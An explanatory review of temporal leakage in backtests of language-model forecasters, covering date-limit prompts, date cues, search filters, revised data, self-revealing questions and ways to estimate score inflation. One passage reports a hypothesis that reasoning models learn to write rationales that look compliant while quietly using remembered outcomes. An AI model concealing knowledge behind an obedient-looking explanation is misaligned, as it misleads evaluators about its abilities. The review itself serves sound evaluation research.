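| | No date limit | "Use nothing after January 1, 2023" |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer directly** | Baseline | Simulated ignorance |
| **Reason in writing first** | Baseline with reasoning | Simulated ignorance with reasoning |

The models had an average Brier score of 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Metaculus users' forecasts from the first two weeks of each question scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the newer questions were only slightly harder for people. Li and colleagues label the models' scores as results under the date limit, but the difference of 0.13 is nearly twice the difference they report for that condition elsewhere, so the scores probably come from the baseline.

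The instruction closed 48% of the models' gap between older and newer questions. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data includes so much coverage of elections and wars.

The fixed as-of date makes the remaining gap harder to interpret. On January 1, 2023, the older questions were less than 16 months from resolution, while the newer ones were more than two years away. Distant events are usually harder to predict, so even a model that followed the instruction perfectly might have done worse on the newer questions. The human scores don't correct for this, because Metaculus users made their forecasts soon after each question opened.

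Comparing two models on the same questions avoids that problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 did better than GPT-5.1, whose cutoff is September 2024, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 (lower is better). On questions whose outcomes neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better, at 0.21 against 0.23. So DeepSeek's lead on the late-2024 questions probably came from what it had learned about those months.

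It is unclear how many of the answers could have been in DeepSeek's training data, because Li and colleagues give its cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, some of the questions may have resolved after the data ended. Part of DeepSeek's lead, and of the wider gap between older and newer questions, may also come from recency, a model's legitimate advantage on events close to its training cutoff. Scores alone can't separate this advantage from leakage.

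These uncertainties affect the size of the failure more than the conclusion. Li and colleagues recommend against using simulated ignorance to measure forecasting ability, though they tested only prompts, not methods that change a model's training or how it generates text.

### The date can be a reminder

An instruction to ignore everything after a certain date has to state that date, which may itself prompt the model to remember the period. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) checked for this by changing the date while keeping the economic data the same.

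One prompt tells the model that it is May 15, 2005, and forbids it to use any knowledge from after May 2002 except a few current statistics: US interest rates are at 3.0%, growth is 3.6% and inflation is 3.5%. The model has to forecast the interest rate a year later. Another version keeps the statistics and the May 2002 limit but sets the current date long after the model's release. If the model followed the May 2002 limit, the two versions should produce the same spread of forecasts.

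None of the tested models passed. A failure means that the model's accuracy on past data is a poor guide to how well it will forecast. It doesn't show how much the model remembered, because a careful forecaster might have some reason to treat identical figures differently in a distant future.

Jia measured the date's effect more precisely, using the HindsightBench market task. For each month, a model made eight predictions. Some prompts included the correct date, some had no date, and some attached a date 66 months away from the true one. Jia then compared 11 crisis months, from 2008–09, 2020 and 2022, with 36 calm months. The measure was:

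Crisis gap = share of pessimistic predictions in crisis months − share in calm months

Date effect = crisis gap with the date − crisis gap without it

The economic data are the same in both conditions, so a positive date effect means the date itself made the model gloomier about the crises. The effect was statistically clear in all six models from 2026 and four of the five from 2025, but in none of the three 2024 models for which Jia could measure it. Model size didn't explain the difference between years. A Qwen3.6 model that uses only about 3 billion of its weights at a time had a date effect of 23.7 percentage points, while a similar model from the previous generation had 6.3, too small to distinguish from zero. The older Llama 3.1 70B could often recall what the market had done, but the date didn't noticeably change its predictions.

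When the date was false, pessimism tended to depend on the date rather than the data. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the crisis gap was 49.5 points wider when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

Some of this pessimism would have been reasonable at the time. In October 2008, people knew that banks were failing, even if a table of economic data didn't show it. The date may therefore prompt the model to recall what people knew then as well as what happened later, and the test doesn't fully separate the two.

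Leaving out the date solves only part of the problem. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date added 14.4 points to the crisis gap, and other identifying details added another 19.4. Results can also depend on how a company runs the model. Qwen3.6-27B had a date effect of 19.3 points at one level of numerical precision and 5.6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero, at another. An evaluator should therefore test the exact version in use. The full set of tests cost about $19 for GPT-5.4-mini, $29 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and at least $115 for GPT-5.5, far less than a full trading backtest.

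### What an agent chooses to look up

An agent that can search also decides what to read, and a remembered outcome could influence that choice. For example, an agent that recalls that a company's sales soared the following year might search that company's earlier filings closely for signs of growth but only skim its rival's. Every document it cited would come from the permitted period, but the selection would be biased.

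Ye (2026), in *Auditing Future-Memory Use in Point-in-Time Language Agents*, calls this problem temporal policy contamination, where "policy" means the agent's way of choosing actions. It occurs when what an agent looks up shifts systematically in the direction predicted by a separate test of its knowledge of later facts. The definition requires that all documents available to the agent predate the as-of date.

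Ye tested for it with 48 historical comparisons between US public companies. In each, an agent had to predict which of two companies would grow its revenue faster in the next fiscal year, using only filings from before the as-of date. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Ye first asked both models for the companies' later revenues without giving them any documents, and counted answers within 5% of the true figure as correct. Qwen was right 49% of the time and DeepSeek 84%.

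The agents then did each comparison twice, once with the companies' real names and once with placeholders. Ye predicted that if a model remembered one company's later revenue better than the other's, it would focus more of its research on that company when given the real names.

Neither model behaved as predicted. Qwen showed no clear shift across its 28 relevant comparisons. DeepSeek shifted the other way across its 20, giving a smaller share of its research to the company it recalled better. The share of its actions moved by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, where either end means researching only one company. This may be because DeepSeek could already recall some of what it would have looked up. The placeholders also didn't fully hide the companies, because DeepSeek could identify 79% of them from the text of their filings and Qwen 66%.

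In new runs with placeholder names, Ye then included one company's true future revenue in DeepSeek's prompt, and repeated the comparison with the other company's figure instead. If the model had less need to research a company whose result it knew, its attention should have shifted to the rival. The measured shifts were in that direction but small enough to be due to chance.

The agent's conclusions changed more than its research did. Its final choice moved toward the company whose revenue it knew in 17 of the 48 comparisons, moved away in four and stayed the same in 27. The future fact could therefore change the answer without clearly changing the research. Remembered facts may not have the same effect, since a figure in the prompt is easier to notice and use. But an evaluator who checked only the documents' dates and the balance of the searches could have missed the influence.

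### How much a clean rationale can prove

Many models write out their reasoning, so evaluators can check it for later information. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o check the written reasoning in their experiment for references to anything after January 1, 2023. On a sample of 36, its verdicts agreed with human reviewers' 94% of the time. Reasoning models avoided such references in 98.8% of cases, and other models in 98.2%. The reasoning models' written reasoning was also more often free of contradictions, at 99.4% compared with 96.7% for the other models.

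The reasoning models had a larger gap in Brier score between older and newer questions than the other models did. When the models answered directly under the date limit, the gap was 0.086 for reasoning models and 0.064 for the others. With written reasoning, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues propose that training rewards reasoning models for both correct answers and explanations that look obedient, so they learn to justify an outcome they remember without mentioning that they remember it. The experiment doesn't test this hypothesis. Only three of the nine models were reasoning models, and they may simply have remembered more.

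The result seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reasoning models did better on questions like the one about the Tokyo Olympics. But a model can answer that question by working out what the schedule was in 2018. Most forecasting questions can't be answered this way, so a remembered outcome may still influence the probability the model gives.

A model's explanation may give readers little evidence of whether it remembered the outcome. In an example from Eliseev and Seleznev, the Chinese model Kimi K2 answered the interest-rate question set in May 2005 by forecasting 5.0% for May 2006, which matched the actual rate. In its explanation, the model reasoned only from how the US central bank had behaved in the 1990s. That explanation is consistent with the model having remembered the rate, but also with it having made a good guess from the earlier pattern.

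A rationale is more informative when it contains a later fact. When asked under the 2023 limit whether any new country would join NATO that year, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and noted that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the decision. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited a report from November 25, 2024, when asked about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon. Li and colleagues present the ceasefire question as one whose answer the model couldn't have known. The cited report suggests that it may have known, since the question's deadline was January 1, 2025, and they list the model's cutoff as that same month.

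Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, developed a way to measure how much such facts matter. They split a rationale into separate claims and check when each became public. They then show the model different combinations of the claims and estimate how much each one changes its forecast on average, a quantity known as the Shapley value. The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that comes from later claims:

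Leakage rate = influence of later claims ÷ influence of all claims

The calculation treats claims that raise the forecast the same as claims that lower it. If three claims have influences of 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, and only the first depends on later information, the rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.20 = 50%. An incidental mention of a later date adds almost nothing to the rate if it doesn't affect the forecast.

On 1,942 questions from before the models' cutoffs, with only a date limit in the prompt, the average rate was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. On questions from after the cutoffs, the rate was between 0.2% and 0.6%, and the models sometimes invented future events. So a later date in a rationale is strong evidence of leakage only if the fact attached to it is real.

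The method can detect later facts that a rationale uses openly, but not knowledge that affects the forecast without appearing in the text. Claude's 1.0% could mean that it largely ignored later events or that it rarely wrote them down. To find out whether a forecast was independent of later events, an evaluator has to test the forecast itself, for example by changing the date in the prompt or using questions whose outcomes the model can't have seen.

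## Can search results and test questions be kept free of later information?

A model that never learned an outcome in training can still find it out during a backtest, either from its search results or from the question itself. To prevent this, researchers usually filter the search by date and choose questions that someone could have asked on the as-of date. Both precautions let a good deal of later information through. Better methods exist, but most leave the evaluator with fewer pages to search or fewer questions to ask.

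### What a date filter lets through

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on questions from Metaculus tournaments that resolved between 2021 and 2025. For each question, a language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries, and the researchers collected about 100 pages from each search engine with the filter set to the day the question opened.

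GPT-OSS-120B rated each page from 0 to 4 for how much later information it revealed. A 3 meant the page contained a major clue, such as the decisive fact for one part of the question, and a 4 meant it revealed the answer.

| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 393 | 389 |
| Pages collected | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with any later information | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page rated 3 or 4 | 71.0% | 81.2% |
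| Questions with at least one page rated 4 | 41.0% | 54.8% |

One of the questions, which opened in November 2021, asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filter let through a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017, but its owners had kept updating it through 2023. The filter also let through a 2016 article that contained no later information, but a box of related articles on the same page mentioned a launch in December 2023.

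Some pages carry the wrong date. For a question from November 2021 about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, one search result was labeled as last updated in 2020, but its text mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. An evaluator who double-checked the date on the page would still have accepted it.

A page can also reveal that an event didn't happen by not mentioning it. One question from October 2021 was whether the United States and Iran would go to war by 2024, and one search result was a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one.

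To measure the effect on forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B on 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after the end of its training data. Each question had at least one page rated 4. With no documents, the model's average Brier score was 0.244, barely better than always answering 50%. With only clean pages, about 74 per question, it was 0.242. With only the pages rated 3 or 4, about five per question, it was 0.108.

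That improvement is probably larger than it would be in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions whose answers had leaked and gave the model the leaking pages without the dozens of others that a search would return. The page ratings are also uncertain. The same model rated the pages and made the forecasts, so it could misread a page in the same way twice. It also had the correct answer when it rated the pages, which may have made some clues look stronger than they would to a forecaster. Two people rated 134 of the pages and agreed with the model on 76%, counting ratings of 0 and 1 as the same. The model may also have missed some leaks because the researchers cut long pages down to the most relevant passages.

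The audit found fewer leaks for recent dates. About 46% of Google's pages contained later information when the filter was set to 2021, compared with 27% for 2025, presumably because site owners have had longer to update the older pages. But a few weeks can be enough. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved what four commercial search services returned in September 2026 for questions that were still open on two prediction markets, where people bet on future events. After the events, they took 60 settled questions and ran the same searches again. Three of the services could exclude pages published after a chosen date. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then made forecasts from each set of results:

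| Search results | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Saved before the event (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Repeated with Serper's date filter | 43% | 0.194 |
| Repeated with Tavily's date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
| Repeated with Exa's date filter | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% for the saved results is a rough estimate of the test's error rate, because most of those cases were facts that were already public or mistakes by the model that checked for leaks. Serper's improvement over the saved results could be due to chance, but the other two improvements were too large for that. Most of the questions were about sports and culture, where sites often replace a match preview with the final score, so other subjects may leak less.

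A date filter can also remove too much. Only 37% of the documents that Tao and colleagues collected had a publication date. A filter that rejected undated pages would leave the agent with far less than it could have found at the time, and the test would understate the agent's ability.

### Reading the pages before the agent does

Because dates are unreliable, many evaluators have a second model read each result and discard any that contain later information. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a system with four safeguards: a date filter, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on the agent's other tools, and a block on the web pages that settle the questions. The system's developers also avoid commercial models' built-in search, because they can enforce the date filter only on their own search tool.

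Screening of this kind can reduce leakage to a low level. In *OracleProto* (2026), OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol checked 10,000 search results that had already passed a screen and flagged 137, or 1.37%. Human reviewers agreed with all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. The technical report *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives a similar figure of about 1.65% for its system's search results. The developers concluded that leaks made no material difference to the system's performance, even when they assumed it had no skill on any question that seemed affected.

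These figures are much lower than the 33% in the audit of Google. Part of the difference may be that the AIA developers checked search excerpts and cited passages, while El Lahib and colleagues checked whole pages. The rates are also per result, and an agent may read dozens of results for one question. If 1.37% of results leak at random, an agent that reads 50 has about a 50% chance of seeing at least one leak (1 − 0.9863⁵⁰). Real leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the share of affected questions smaller, but readers can't work out that share if an evaluator reports only the rate per result.

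The screening model can distort the test if it is given the answer. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, criticize a system called Agentic Time Machine for this reason. Its filter reads each question along with the correct answer. It withheld a correct forecast of award nominations, even though the forecast was published two days before the announcement and was therefore legitimate evidence.

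Wang and colleagues instead use a reviewer that sees only the page and the as-of date. It withheld 16% of the 302,561 pages it checked. When they had the same model review 3,087 pages again with more reasoning, its decisions matched 95.7% of the time. Only 14 pages passed the first review but counted as leaks in the second. The reviewer is therefore consistent, though a model may make the same mistake both times.

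When a backtest discards an updated page, the agent never sees the original version either. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original may have supported the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have had to weigh that misleading article against the other evidence. Without it, the agent's forecast may look better than it would have been at the time, even if no later information gets through.

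### Old pages in today's order

A search engine ranks pages using present-day software and data. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "wuhan", restricted to pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became widely known only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. A search in 2018 would probably have put other things first. An agent in a backtest set in 2018 could take the results as a hint that virology in Wuhan was about to matter, even if every page was authentic and correctly dated.

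Their search for "jan 6", limited to pages from before 2020, returned two kinds of leak. The top result had the wrong date and contained later information. The next was an article about the Electoral College, whose appearance they attribute to the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. That example is weaker, because Congress already usually counted the electoral votes on January 6.

A comparison between two other dates is more persuasive. With results limited to before 2022, a search for "October 7" returned several articles about conflict in the Middle East, even though Hamas's attack on Israel on that date didn't happen until 2023. A search for "June 18" with the same limit returned mostly neutral pages about the date and didn't mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. Nobody can rerun Google as it was in 2021, so Paleka and colleagues present these cases as strong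 suspicions.

The order of search results can reveal later information, which a filter that reads pages one at a time can't catch. Storing old copies of the pages doesn't solve this if a current search engine still ranks them. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with a simple word-matching formula or an older model, but warn that the results may be much less useful. Wang and colleagues use word matching for part of their system, an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before the as-of date. Their formula gives more weight to rare words, and they calculate each word's rarity using only documents from before that date.

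Saving the results of real searches before the event keeps later information out entirely. It also preserves differences between search services that would be hard to reconstruct afterward. When Tao and colleagues saved results this way, they sent the same initial queries to four services at the same times, and about four in five of the web addresses came from only one service. The evaluator therefore needs to know which service an agent used. This method works only for tests planned in advance, because nobody can go back and save results for a decision that has already been made.

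### Figures that changed later

Databases can leak in a similar way, because a record may keep its original date after someone has corrected the number. In November 2001, a month before it went bankrupt, the US energy company Enron announced that it was restating its accounts back to 1997. It cut its reported net income by about $96 million for 1997, $113 million for 1998, $250 million for 1999 and $132 million for 2000. The total reduction over almost four years was $586 million, or about 20%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Enron Reissues Financial Reports*. Enron also raised its reported debt for the end of 2000 by $628 million, to $10.86 billion, according to *Subtract Half a Billion* (2001) in the business magazine CFO.

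Suppose an agent in a backtest must decide whether to buy Enron shares in April 2001. If the database contains the restated accounts, the agent will see lower profits and more debt than outside investors could have seen at the time. It may then avoid the shares and appear to have good judgment. A grader using the same database might compare an analyst's 2001 report with the restated figures and wrongly conclude that the analyst had been careless. For both purposes, the evaluator needs the figures Enron first published, even though they were wrong. Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer contain them.

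Financial researchers call a database "point-in-time" if it preserves what was available on each date. Breitschwerdt (2015), in *Point-In-Time vs. Lagged Fundamentals*, defines such data by two questions researchers can answer with it: "When was the information known?" and "What information was known at the time?" A common shortcut is to take a current database and assume that each figure became public a few months after the period it covers. This delay approximates the publication date, but the figure itself may be a correction the company made years later.

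Breitschwerdt found that backtests with point-in-time data gave significantly different results from backtests that used the shortcut. S&P Global (2019) reached the same conclusion about the shortcut after examining a restated quarter from ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company. S&P published both papers and sells point-in-time data, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. However, the Enron figures show how large the corrections can be.

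Government statistics need the same care because agencies often revise their first estimates. One of Wang and colleagues' questions, set on July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter will exceed the first estimate for the first quarter, which was 0.6%. If the question used a later revision of the first-quarter figure, the agent would have to predict whether growth would exceed a number that nobody had seen on July 1.

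### Questions that could have only one answer

Even with clean search results and original data, a test question may reveal its own answer. In 2021, someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. Paleka and colleagues imagine using this question in a backtest in 2025, when the answer was known because she had died in 2022. Nobody could have confirmed a "yes" until 2026, when she would have turned 100. A model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is "no" without any information about her health.

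Logical leakage arises when evaluators collect questions that have already resolved, including some whose deadlines are still in the future. Such a question can be in the test only if something settled it early. For example, a dataset by Halawi and colleagues contains questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, which could hardly have resolved by January 2024 unless a war had already started.

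Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset had resolved early in this way, so they required no forecasting. In PROPHET, a dataset of questions that resolved by August 2024, the share was at least 10%. If a model has an average Brier score of 0.20 on ordinary questions but perfectly answers the 10% that resolved early, its overall average improves to 0.18. To deduce these answers, the model has to infer that it is taking a backtest, but a model that tends to overestimate the chance of dramatic events will also do well by accident if most of the early questions resolved "yes".

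To prevent this, Paleka and colleagues propose using a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. Under this rule, an evaluator could not have used the question about the Queen until her hundredth birthday, and could not use the one about Sudan until 2036.

The rule is easy to break, even for researchers who take leakage seriously. Wang and colleagues included only questions that had been settled by mid-September 2026, but some had deadlines as late as the end of December. One of their questions was whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30. That question could hardly have been settled by mid-September unless OpenAI had already released the model.

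Following the rule excludes many questions, especially about the distant future. A question with a ten-year deadline can't be used for ten years, and by then new models will probably have learned the outcome in training. To test a model whose training data end in January 2026, an evaluator working in December 2026 needs questions with as-of dates after January and deadlines before December, which limits forecasts to at most 11 months ahead. This limit is getting shorter, and Paleka and colleagues warn that a model that forecasts well over a few weeks may not do so over several years.

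### Questions written after the event

Evaluators who need more questions can have a language model write them from old news articles. For example, an article from November 2024 might supply the answer to a question dated October 2024. This method can produce thousands of questions on many subjects, but journalists mostly report things that happened, so they write about schools closing in Nevada and not about schools staying open in Washington.

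As a result, the questions can be ones that nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues cite a question from Daily Oracle, a benchmark generated from news stories: "Will a body be found inside a trash can" on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024? A sensible forecaster would put the chance close to zero, but the answer is "yes". A forecaster who knows that the question came from a news story should say "yes", because the details would otherwise be very hard to explain. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the benchmark's questions are too specific in this way, though they say this judgment is subjective.

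They also tested how much the wording of the questions reveals the answers. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model released in 2021, on some of the benchmark's earlier questions and tested it on later ones. DeBERTa had no access to documents and predated the events, but it still answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, in a set where guessing would give 50%. On four-option questions, where guessing would give 25%, its accuracy reached 80%. When the researchers generated new four-option questions with a more recent model and better instructions, accuracy fell to 55%, still more than twice the chance rate. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, its accuracy was 55% and 59% respectively, much closer to the 50% that guessing would give.

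Wang and colleagues report that in OpenForesight, another set of questions generated from news, more than 40% of the selected questions contained the text of the answer before the developers edited them.

Some events are also missing from the test because nobody wrote about them. Suppose a company closes in early 2025. An investor in 2024 could have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would have been zero. But journalists are unlikely to report the missing revenue of a company that no longer exists, so a question generator that relies on news will probably never produce this question. The test will therefore contain too few failures. Finance researchers call this survivorship bias, which makes investment funds look better when a database omits the ones that closed.

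One partial remedy is to add a second version of each question, with a detail changed so that the answer becomes "no". This balances the answers, but the questions remain strangely specific. A better approach is to choose questions using only what people knew on the as-of date. Wang and colleagues use calendars, published beforehand, of upcoming company results, central bank decisions and official statistics. They turn each entry into a question with a fixed template and set any threshold by a rule that uses only earlier figures. For example, the threshold for a central bank decision is the interest rate already in force.

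Calendars leave out unscheduled events, so Wang and colleagues also look for pending events in earlier news and on Polymarket, a prediction market. Their first set of questions didn't fully follow their method. The AI agents that wrote questions on geopolitics, sports, culture, health and weather initially searched the open web, and they wrote some questions with the outcomes visible.

The source of the questions can also affect how often the answer is "yes". In an earlier trial set mostly on March 1, 2026, 63% of the 232 questions written by AI agents resolved "yes", compared with 22% of the 300 taken from Polymarket. The gap may only reflect what the two sources ask about. But a forecaster who answered 22% to every Polymarket question would have had a Brier score of about 0.17 without knowing anything about the events, so evaluators should report that baseline alongside a model's score.

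### True facts chosen later

An evaluator can avoid search by giving the agent a short briefing on the situation at the as-of date, but someone has to decide what goes into it. In *Frontier Autolab*, Ghosh (2026) ran a simulation in which language models managed a fictional technology company through nine periods, starting in 1990 and ending with a forecast for 2040. At the start of each period, the models received a briefing that could contain only facts already public by then, and they decided what kind of business the company should become. For the six periods from 1990 to 2020, a judge compared their decision with what had happened.

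In one run, the 1990 briefing highlighted a researcher's 1989 proposal for a hypertext system at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The proposal was real and predated the decision, but it led to the World Wide Web, and few people in 1990 would have singled it out from the other technical proposals of the time. Ghosh calls it briefing-selection leakage when each fact is old enough to include but the choice of facts depends on what happened later.

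The simulation's design made this likely, because the judge that scored the company's decisions also wrote the briefings and knew how history had turned out. Ghosh recommends giving the two jobs to separate authors. That would prevent a judge from shaping the next test around its earlier verdicts, but a new author who knows about the Web could still choose the same proposal. It would be safer to fix a selection rule in advance, such as including every technology story a particular newspaper published in the previous month.

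Ghosh's example doesn't show how much a selective briefing changes decisions. The company in that run treated the Web as something to consider later and never built a product. There were only four runs, and in each the same model played both the company and the judge. Across the runs, the company tended to score higher in periods where the judge found more hindsight in its decisions, but that hindsight could have come from the model's training or from the briefings.

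Selective briefings aren't limited to simulations. The author of a medical case report usually knows the final diagnosis when deciding which symptoms to mention.

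## How much of a backtest score is due to leakage?

Filters and instructions rarely remove all leakage, so an evaluator needs to know how much the remaining leakage changed a model's score. Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.15 in a backtest. The result is still useful if the model would have scored 0.16 without leakage. But if it would have scored 0.24, it has almost no forecasting skill, since always answering 50% gives 0.25.

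*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) treats a backtest score as a mixture of skill, recency and leakage. Skill is the forecasting ability that the evaluator wants to measure. Recency is legitimate knowledge that depends on how close a question is to the model's training cutoff. It usually helps most near the cutoff, because the model's knowledge goes out of date after that. Leakage is knowledge of the outcome, or of later events that point to it.

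They define leakage inflation, B, over the questions that resolved before the cutoff:

B = honest expected loss − observed loss

"Loss" means any penalty for error, such as the Brier score. The honest loss is what the same model would have scored using only legitimate information. If the observed Brier score is 0.15 and the honest one would have been 0.19, the difference, B, is 0.04, and the evaluator should add B to the observed score and report 0.19.

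Nobody can observe the honest loss. Retraining the model without the later text would reveal it, but outsiders can't retrain a commercial model. A substitute model trained early enough to avoid leakage on every question would be too out of date to represent the model being tested.

### Why a drop after the cutoff proves little

The usual check for leakage compares a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does worse on the later ones, the evaluator concludes that it had memorized some of the earlier answers.

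Zhang and Stadie ran this check on five leading models, using questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that draws on prediction markets and forecasting sites. Each question had resolved at least 30 days after the model's documented cutoff, so the model should have been unable to memorize the answer. The researchers split each model's questions at the median date and compared the two halves. The score was the crowd's Brier score minus the model's, so a higher number meant the model did better relative to the crowd.

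Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An evaluator using the usual check would have flagged all four as remembering outcomes from after their training data ended.

The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017, but it had the latest cutoff and so the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie limited all five models to that same period, March to July 2026, the gaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.017 and none was clearly different from zero. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The differences between models had come mostly from the lengths of their test periods.

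Zhang and Stadie also take this result as support for the documented cutoffs, but it is weaker evidence for that. If GPT-5's training data had run a few months past its documented cutoff of September 2024, the affected questions would also have dropped out of the common period, and GPT-5's gap would have shrunk in the same way. Leakage could therefore have added a little to some of the four gaps, but it could explain all four only if three companies had given cutoffs that were too early for their models.

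### Why more questions don't help

Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't determine B, however many questions the backtest contains. The observed loss equals the honest loss for questions after the cutoff, but for earlier questions it is the honest loss minus the effect of leakage, and the backtest measures only that difference.

Suppose the observed loss on the earlier questions averages 0.15. The honest loss could be 0.15 with no inflation, 0.20 with an inflation of 0.05, or 1, the worst possible score, with an inflation of 0.85. All of these would produce the same data. The later questions can't show which is correct, because recency means that honest performance may change over time in any way. The inflation B could therefore be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions would make the 0.15 estimate more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

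The proof assumes only that leakage stops at the cutoff and doesn't make the average score worse. The top of the range is unrealistic, and an evaluator could reasonably assume that the honest model would do at least as well as always answering 50%, which would narrow the range to between 0 and 0.10. But that assumption isn't derived from the scores, and even the narrower range allows for anything from no leakage to a model with no skill.

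The theorem also applies to a model whose scores don't drop. Leakage could improve the earlier scores while easier questions improve the later ones by the same amount, so steady scores are not evidence that a backtest is free of leakage.

### Where leakage helps most

To work out which questions leakage affects, Zhang and Stadie use a simple model of partial memory. They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value toward the true outcome:

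Leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The weight w is the share of the distance covered. It is 0 if the model uses no leaked information and 1 if the model repeats the outcome.

Suppose an event happened, so the outcome is 1, and the model's forecast without leakage would have been 0.3. If leakage gives the outcome a weight of w = 0.5, the leaked forecast is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. The Brier score falls from (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. This gain of 0.3675 is 75% of the 0.49 that the model would have gained by remembering the outcome perfectly.

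This happens because the Brier score squares the error. The pull multiplies the error by (1 − w), so it multiplies the squared error by (1 − w)². If b0 is the honest Brier score on the question, the gain is:

b0 − (1 − w)² × b0 = b0 × w(2 − w)

Even w = 0.3 brings 51% of the full gain, so a faint memory can distort a backtest considerably.

The formula also shows that the same memory improves the score more on some questions than on others. If the honest forecast in the example had been 0.9, b0 would have been only 0.01, and w = 0.5 would have improved the score by 0.0075, about a fiftieth of the original gain. Leakage should therefore inflate scores most on questions whose outcomes were surprising and well covered in the training data. Two models that remember the same share of outcomes can have scores inflated by very different amounts, so that share is a poor guide to how much a score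 needs correcting.

For tasks that a model either passes or fails, such as programming problems, the formula is different. If the model would solve a problem with probability p0 without leakage, and it reproduces a memorized solution with probability w, leakage raises its success rate by w(1 − p0). Leakage still helps most on problems the model would otherwise fail, but the gain is proportional to w, so a model half as likely to reproduce the solution gets only half the gain.

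In both versions, leaked information always moves the answer in the right direction. A model might instead remember an early news report that proved wrong, which would make its forecast worse. The two methods below measure the net effect, so they don't depend on this assumption.

### Two ways to measure inflation

Since the scores alone aren't enough, Zhang and Stadie propose also using either a known cutoff date or a second model that is free of leakage.

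If the model's training cutoff is known, the evaluator can look for a sudden jump in the loss at that date, a method called regression discontinuity. Without leakage, performance should change gradually as the model's knowledge ages, whereas memorization of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. An abrupt rise in the loss there is therefore probably due to leakage, assuming nothing else changes at that date, including the difficulty of the questions.

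The jump can understate or overstate leakage. It will be too small if few articles about the latest outcomes had reached the training data, or if some questions were practically settled before they formally resolved, such as an election with decisive polls. It will be too large if training on leaked outcomes also makes the model worse at later questions. Documented cutoffs are often wrong, in which case the test looks for the jump at the wrong date. Even a correct jump measures leakage only near the cutoff. Estimating leakage for older questions requires extrapolating a curve of performance without leakage backward, and the estimate may depend heavily on the curve chosen.

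The other method, called difference-in-differences, compares the model with a clean control, a model that couldn't have seen the outcomes:

B = change in the tested model's loss − change in the control's loss

Both changes are measured from the earlier questions to the later ones, after adjusting the two periods to have the same mix of questions. If the tested model's loss rises by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, B is 0.02. The control can be better or worse overall than the tested model, but without leakage, the performance of both has to change by the same amount over time.

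A weak or outdated control may know so little about either period that its performance barely changes between them. The evaluator then subtracts too little and mistakes the tested model's more recent knowledge for leakage. Zhang and Stadie showed this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose estimated inflation was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the control and 0.055 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end in 2021. Neither estimate was clearly different from zero. If the control's performance falls more steeply than the tested model's, the evaluator subtracts too much, which hides leakage.

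Good controls are hard to find because a model old enough to be clean of leakage is often much older than the models it is compared with. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) examined data on 12 models and 11 benchmarks. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a training cutoff on or after the release date, leaving no clean model for comparison. The researchers found a stable effect only when they used a benchmark released midway through the range of cutoffs, so that the exposed and clean models were of similar ability.

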